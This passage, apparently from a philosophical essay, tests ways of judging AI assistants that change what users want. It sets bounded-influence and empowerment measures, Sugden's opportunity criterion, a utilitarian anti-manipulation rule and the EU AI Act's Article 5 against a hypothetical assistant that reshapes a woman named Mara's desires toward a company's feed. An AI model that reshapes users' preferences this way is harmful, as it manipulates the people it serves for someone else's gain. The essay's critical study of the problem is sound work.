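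| Sound beliefs | Error in the factual beliefs behind preferences, which must not grow | Passes if the assistant misled her about nothing | Passes |
| Empowerment | Control over what happens next, when preferences are uncertain | Unclear | Probably passes |

The demand for sound beliefs is the easiest to measure, because beliefs can be checked against facts. One standard measure squares the gap between a person's confidence and the truth. If Mara is 80 per cent sure that her friends are too busy to see her, and they aren't, her error is 0.8² = 0.64. If hearing the truth lowers her confidence to 10 per cent, the error falls to 0.01. This demand would cover many of the documented effects of chatbots, but it would not protect Mara if she had no false beliefs.

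Coherence and endorsement are harder to measure, and they give the wrong answer in Mara's case, if they give one at all. Before the assistant arrived, she spent her evenings on the feed, although she was more deeply committed to writing and friendship. Thorough reshaping removes that conflict and also produces the final preferences by which she endorses the change. Kanwal and Tran mention that one could require endorsement over a longer period, but this helps only if some of her earlier preferences last into that period.

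Bounded influence is the one demand that the reshaping assistant seems bound to fail. Kanwal and Tran define the influence of a policy π at time *t* as

Δ(*t*) = *d*(*E*<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], *E*<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]),

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the person's preferences, π₀ is the baseline policy, *E* is an average over what might happen and *d* is a measure of distance. If *d* simply adds up the changes in each desire, and Mara's desires would otherwise have stayed as they were, the assistant has moved her by 7 + 5 + 8 = 20 points. Kanwal and Tran cap both this distance at each moment and its sum over time.

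The formula has some odd results. Because it adds up the distances, a change that lasts 100 weeks uses 100 times as much of the allowance as one that lasts a week, so the rule most restricts the piano teacher whose pupil loves music for life. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. An assistant that is equally likely to raise or lower Mara's desire to see her friends by 5 points leaves the average unchanged and scores zero. Measuring the distance in each possible outcome before averaging would fix this. One practical advantage of averages is that a randomised trial can estimate them. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots is roughly this kind of measurement, with the cold chatbots as the baseline.

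Choosing the baseline and the limits is difficult, and Kanwal and Tran leave both open. They suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education. They also say that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate for addiction or discrimination, where someone may need to intervene. So Owen's therapist stays within the limit only if we compare her with other competent therapists, and we choose that comparison because we already think his gambling needs treatment.

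Empowerment has the same gap. It is commonly measured by how much a person's actions control what happens next. If Mara can choose among four kinds of evening and each choice reliably works, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of control, both before and after the reshaping. Kanwal and Tran say that a system should also preserve her flexibility in what she values, which is closer to our concern here, but they don't give a measure of it.

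### Opportunities to get whatever one wants

The economist Robert Sugden's criterion, as he restates it in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, is that each person should have the opportunity, whenever she faces a choice, to satisfy whatever preferences she then wants to act on. It doesn't matter whether those preferences are good or where they came from. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day. He passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks, which he normally dislikes, hesitates and buys one. He wouldn't have bought it if the shop had put the drinks on a lower shelf. The placement produced his desire, but he still values being able to satisfy it.

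Sugden's main example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. Joe likes risks when he is unhappy and avoids them when he is happy, so he may buy the ticket, cheer up and sell it at a loss of £2. If we score his options by a weighted average of his utility in the two moods, he does better with the option to buy or the option to sell removed, whatever the weights. Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably value having both options, because each time he did what he wanted to do at that moment, and he needn't disown either act.

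Sugden makes this precise by considering all the preferences that Joe might have. A set *R* of options is at least as good as a set *S* if, for every option in *S*, *R* contains one that every possible preference ranks at least as high. Suppose Joe has already bought the ticket. Being able either to keep it or to sell it at a loss counts as better than only being able to keep it, because some of his possible preferences favour selling.

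The criterion also avoids the problem with judging nudges by people's later approval. Sunstein himself acknowledges this problem in a passage Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*. Sugden doesn't ask whether people are better off, so it doesn't matter to him if a nudge has changed how they would answer that question.

He can also rank Mara's two assistants correctly. The helpful one frees her evenings, which gives her options she lacked. The reshaping one changes only what she wants, and Sugden's criterion doesn't count this as a benefit, however satisfied she becomes. But the criterion also gives no reason to object to the reshaping, because she could see her friends when she wanted to and can watch the feed now that she wants that instead.

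A system that can change desires also makes it harder to say which preferences a person might have. Losing £2 is worse for Joe by all his possible preferences only if nobody can make him want to be poorer. The more desires a system can produce, the fewer options we can dismiss as worthless, so a company could claim that every video it uploads expands Mara's opportunities.

*Taking psychology seriously*, a paper on Sugden's criterion, objects that Sugden understands agency as a subjective sense. The reshaped Mara would presumably report a strong sense of agency, since she does what she wants every evening. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, holds that opportunity comes before both wellbeing and perceptions of agency, so he needn't rely on her report. But an assistant that weakened her ability to reflect would then not wrong her by his criterion, provided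 her options stayed open.

Sugden says the criterion may need amending for people who want outside limits on their own future choices, for example to resist harmful and addictive products. Markets won't reliably help them, because markets also supply ways around the limits. Owen could buy software that blocks gambling sites and then buy software that unblocks them. Sugden thinks such cases are uncommon. He may be right about shops, but products that reliably create cravings could make such cases much more common.

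Mara's case is easier in one respect, because asking for an assistant that won't change her desires doesn't close off any of her future options. The feed will still be there if she comes to want it. Sugden can say that companies should be free to sell her such an assistant, and would do so if they had to compete for her business. His 2004 paper *The opportunity criterion* gives some support to this reliance on competition. It models an economy in which rational traders compete for profits from irrational consumers, and which satisfies his criterion in equilibrium. A company that controls much of what Mara sees may face less competition than those traders do.

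### A firm rule for utilitarian reasons

A utilitarian can adopt a rule against manipulation without giving up her theory. Hare reserved critical thinking for choosing everyday moral rules, resolving conflicts between them and handling highly unusual cases. He imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who would need no rules, and a "prole" who could only follow them. Real people and companies are in between, and a utilitarian may reasonably think that companies are too biased about their own products to judge whose desires to change.

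The philosopher David McNaughton objected that people can't stay committed to a rule they regard as merely a useful guideline. Hare answered that he managed it himself. The objection matters less for machines, because a developer can build an assistant that never considers making an exception. But whoever writes the rule still has to show that it produces the best results, which means comparing people's lives with and without it. People will want different things in the two cases, so it seems we must first decide which desires count.

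We can avoid that decision if the rule scores higher whichever desires we use. Suppose Mara gets help under the rule, and without it a company tries to change her desires. With probability *g*, the company gives her the thorough change that scores +8. Otherwise it gives her only a compulsive urge to watch the feed, which we assume counts for nothing. Her desires to write and to see her friends then stay at 8 and 6, and her evenings on the feed score −14.

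| Desires used for scoring | With the rule | Without the rule | The rule is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original ones | −4 | −12 | Always |
| Those she has in each outcome | −4 | 8*g* − 14(1 − *g*) | *g* is below about 45% |
| Those the company leaves her with | −10*g* − 2(1 − *g*) | 8*g* − 14(1 − *g*) | *g* is below 40% |

If fewer than 40 per cent of attempts would succeed, the rule is better by all three standards, so a utilitarian can defend it without choosing among them.

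Nobody knows the value of *g*. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that compulsion is a danger, but doesn't show how often it would occur. The result also depends on what companies do when they obey the rule. If they left Mara alone with the feed, which scores −12, the rule would be better, judged by the desires she has in each outcome, only if *g* were below about 9 per cent. *g* will presumably rise as systems improve. A system that almost always succeeded would be one of the highly unusual cases that Hare reserved for critical thinking, and the utilitarian would have to choose whose desires count after all.

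The rule also needs exceptions for the piano teacher and the therapist, or it will do a good deal of harm. The simplest way to define these exceptions is by role and consent, which brings the utilitarian close to the norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour. They accept that one might defend such norms by their consequences, but they prefer to base them on agreement because people are unlikely ever to share a single ranking of consequences.

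### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Legislators have already tried to write a rule of this sort. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
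- This leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator can apply these conditions without a theory of wellbeing, but needs a baseline and some idea of harm. A baseline is easier to establish here than it was for Mara alone, because the article also covers groups, and a randomised trial can supply a baseline for a group. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests. Hardly anyone disputes that such harm is bad for people. Under the recitals, a company need not have intended the harm.

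The ban probably doesn't protect Mara. It covers decisions but not desires, and after the reshaping she may decide to watch the feed with full information and a clear head. She has lost a group of friends and an unwritten novel, which don't obviously fall under health or money. A regulator would have a stronger case if she became depressed or spent her savings on the app. The girl with the slot machine app has better protection, because Article 5(1)(b) separately forbids systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and gambling losses are clearly financial harm.

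The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Several member states missed the August deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) by the end of 2025, so it was still largely unclear how strictly authorities would read conditions such as "appreciably" and "significant".

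The recitals also say that the ban should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. This protects Owen's therapist, and would protect an AI system that she used in treating him. Through consent, Owen's earlier desires determine whether the treatment may go ahead, but he needn't judge his life by them afterwards. The piano pupil is too young to consent, so her parents decide. Nobody asked for Mara's consent. A rule requiring companies to ask before they try to change what someone wants would cover her case, even though she has suffered no harm that clearly counts under the Act, and she could still say yes.
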